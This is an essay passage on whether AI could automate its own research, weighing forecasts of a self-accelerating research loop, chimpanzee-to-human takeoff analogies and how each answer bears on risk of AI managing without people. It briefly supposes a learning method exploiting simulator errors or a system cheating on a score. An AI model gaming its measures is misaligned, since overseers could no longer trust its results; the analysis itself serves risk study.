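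AI itself might shorten the search for a new method. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best. Current models are very persistent and can connect ideas from different fields, but show little sign of asking deep new questions. This is a serious shortcoming in mathematics, where the goal is understanding. AI companies, however, mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the resulting model smarter, which they can test by experiment.

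Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors published it in 2017, but its main ingredients were already known. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have combined them two years earlier. A system that tried many combinations of known ingredients might find the next important design sooner than people would, even without a deep theory of why the design worked.

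There is already some evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the gain to the company's use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both findings concern a company improving its present kind of system, so they do not show AI discovering the different approach that LeCun thinks is necessary.

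Patel accepts that current AI is narrow, saying in his replies to critics that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't replace his video editor. He argues that a narrow skill at AI research would still lead to general ability, because improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, the transformer's inventors designed it for translation, but it also generates images well. If Patel is right, a narrow system with no understanding of kitchens could help design a system that can work in any kitchen.

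### What an automated researcher could measure

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that before an AI can improve a score, someone has to define a score that captures what people want and that the AI can't cheat on. She thinks defining it is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on knowledge from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

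His reply is convincing for games, because an automated researcher could try a new learning method on thousands of unfamiliar games overnight. Wu's objection is stronger for versatility in the physical world. Testing whether a robot can settle into an unfamiliar real house takes hours or days, and someone has to put things back afterward. A simulator would be quicker, but the new method might exploit the simulator's mistakes and fail in real homes.

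Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Patel takes this as good news for automated research, because the gains came mostly from filtering text and generating artificial text, which an AI researcher can do without knowing much about other fields. But robots lack recordings of touch and movement, and filtering can't supply them. If robots need those recordings more than they need a new design, automated research would help them less than it helps language models, unless it also produced much better simulators.

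### How fast research could speed itself up

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Patel does. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil discussed a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research, while the number of chips and the amount of real data stay roughly fixed. He doubts that this loop would last long enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months.

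The disagreement turns on whether research gets harder faster than researchers get quicker. Suppose that AI systems need 12 months to double their own research speed, and that each further doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. Because the systems work twice as fast after every doubling, the time for the doubling after n earlier ones is:

time = 12 × (k / 2)ⁿ months

If k is 1.5, the doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and so on. The total can never exceed 48 months, so progress would become explosive until something else stopped it, such as a shortage of chips. If k is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the loop slows down even though every generation of AI is better than the last. These values of k are invented, and nobody knows the real one.

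| Forecaster, in November 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | A 10 to 20 percent chance of an explosive loop within three years, with a median of 2040 for full automation |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project | A chance of more than 50 percent that such a loop produces superintelligence within three years |

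Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. Erdil is more cautious about the effects of AI doing research, but expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. Erdil also expects it to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Both abilities would be signs of progress toward animal-level versatility but would fall short of it.

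Even if LeCun is correct about current methods, that would be reassuring for only about four years on Patel's forecast, or about 14 on Erdil's median. Fourteen years is enough time to test safeguards and pass laws, but too little to dismiss the subject as science fiction. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even the lower probability calls for a serious plan.

### From chimpanzee to human

LeCun's turbojet comparison assumes that people would have time to make an animal-level machine safe before anyone built a much more capable one. An old argument about evolution suggests they might not. Humans descend from apes that were probably no more capable than chimpanzees. In a short time in evolutionary terms, humans developed language, science and technology and came to dominate the world. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this history as the usual evidence for sudden jumps in AI. If a small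 change in brains had such large effects, a small improvement to a machine as capable as a chimpanzee might have them too.

Some researchers expect the next stage to be just as short. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. It gives the example of Go, where computers took a year to go from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

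Christiano disputed the lesson from evolution in his essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued, in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, that evolution wasn't mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. A chimpanzee has to find food, avoid predators and hold its place in a group. Since evolution hadn't selected strongly for technological ability in chimpanzees, simple changes could easily have made them much better at it. But AI developers try to make their systems useful, so they should find most of the simple improvements early and make steadier progress.

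A commenter on *continuing the takeoffs debate* accepts that such simple changes existed and asks whether AI developers would also overlook some. They may have done so for versatility, because most of the money has gone into language, mathematics and programming, where data and feedback are easy to get. If developers have put little effort into physical versatility, much as evolution hardly selected chimpanzees for technological ability, Christiano's reasoning allows for a sudden improvement once they concentrate on it. But the scarcity of robot data makes a sudden improvement less likely, because a simple change to the network wouldn't supply the missing experience.

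Christiano's argument for steady progress is compatible with his alarm in 2026. The danger he now describes comes from AI systems doing more and more of the research, and that progress can be too fast for people to manage even if it is steady at every step.

### Brains or culture

The comparison with chimpanzees may also overstate how much power intelligence gives. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online forum post by a self-described non-expert, found no general pattern of smarter animals dominating less intelligent ones. Chimpanzees, for example, live alongside leopards but don't control them, and leopards quite often kill chimpanzees. Humans may therefore have crossed a threshold that no other animal reached, and nobody knows whether there is another one above us.

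Culture is the leading candidate for that threshold. People learn from each other, write down what they learn and build on it for generations, so a person today can use mathematics that took thousands of years to develop. A comment under the same post cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's accounts of European explorers who died where local people lived comfortably. The explorers had the same brains as the locals but lacked their knowledge. Another comment quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years.

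Chapman's claim may go too far, since early humans already relied on cooking and other skills they learned from each other. Brains matter too. A chimpanzee raised with access to human knowledge wouldn't become a physicist, so human brains must have changed in some way that made culture possible, although that change alone didn't produce power stations.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding concludes that the step from chimpanzee to human can't be repeated. Humans have symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next, while chimpanzees have neither. A more advanced mind could improve on human science, but it couldn't repeat the step from no science to some. Vinding therefore thinks that comparing AI's rise to this step leads people to overestimate the chance of a single AI suddenly becoming far more capable than humans, though he warns that this is no reason for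 complacency.

Vinding uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is also wider than people assume. Computers needed more than four decades to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion. The gap above the champion seems smaller. Chess players have ratings, and a player who is rated d points below an opponent can expect this share of the points:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

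A beginner at chess has a rating of about 300, and Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would have a rating of about 3600, or 718 points more. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is therefore more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. This is compatible with what happened in Go, because professionals occupy only a small part of the human range and a program can pass through that part quickly.

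But the formula also shows why a small gap at the top isn't reassuring. Carlsen could expect only about 1.6 percent of the points against a perfect opponent rated 718 points above him. In a real conflict, winning matters more than how far the loser is ahead of beginners. There is also no known ceiling for persuasion or AI research like the 3600 rating in chess.

Vinding's other reassurance is that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can understand in general terms what a more intelligent system might do, because it would have to obey the same laws of physics and economics. That is probably true, and it would help people plan. But it doesn't guarantee control, since anyone who knows the rules of chess can understand every move a computer is allowed to make and still lose to it.

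### An animal's versatility with a library's knowledge

If culture explains human power, animal-level AI would start with a large advantage over chimpanzees. Language models have already absorbed far more human writing than any person could read. They can also pass on what they learn by copying their weights or sharing notes, whereas a chimpanzee's discoveries mostly die with it. If someone added a chimpanzee's versatility to a model that could already prove theorems, the resulting system would have human culture from the start, without needing thousands of years to develop its own.

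Animal-level versatility might not immediately produce a superintelligence, for two reasons. First, much human know-how isn't written down, so the system would have to learn it through practice in the physical world, in real time. Second, versatility might not combine easily with what a language model knows. Models can already describe physical events much better than they can predict or control them, which suggests that verbal knowledge doesn't automatically give a model physical skill.

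LeCun imagines building a machine with a cat's abilities first and adding human abilities later. So far, AI has gained some human abilities before animal ones. If animal-level versatility comes last, a machine that reaches it may have few other weaknesses left, so animal-level AI shouldn't count as an early stage with long, predictable progress still to come.

### How each answer bears on risk

AI could cause harm through computers whether or not current methods can reach animal-level versatility, because such harm doesn't require it. The answer matters mainly for how soon AI might be able to manage without people.

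| Answer on versatility | What it implies for risk |
|---|---|
| Scaling current methods is enough | AI could come to need people less and less as companies add robot data and computing power, with no new discovery to serve as a warning |
| Current methods need additions, such as lasting memory or continual learning | The risk could rise quickly once developers find additions that work, because they could add them to models that already have human knowledge |
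| A different approach is needed, and people have to find it | AI that can do without human labor is probably many years away, though nobody can say how many |
| A different approach is needed, and AI can help find it | The delay could be a few years on Patel's forecast, or more than a decade on Erdil's |
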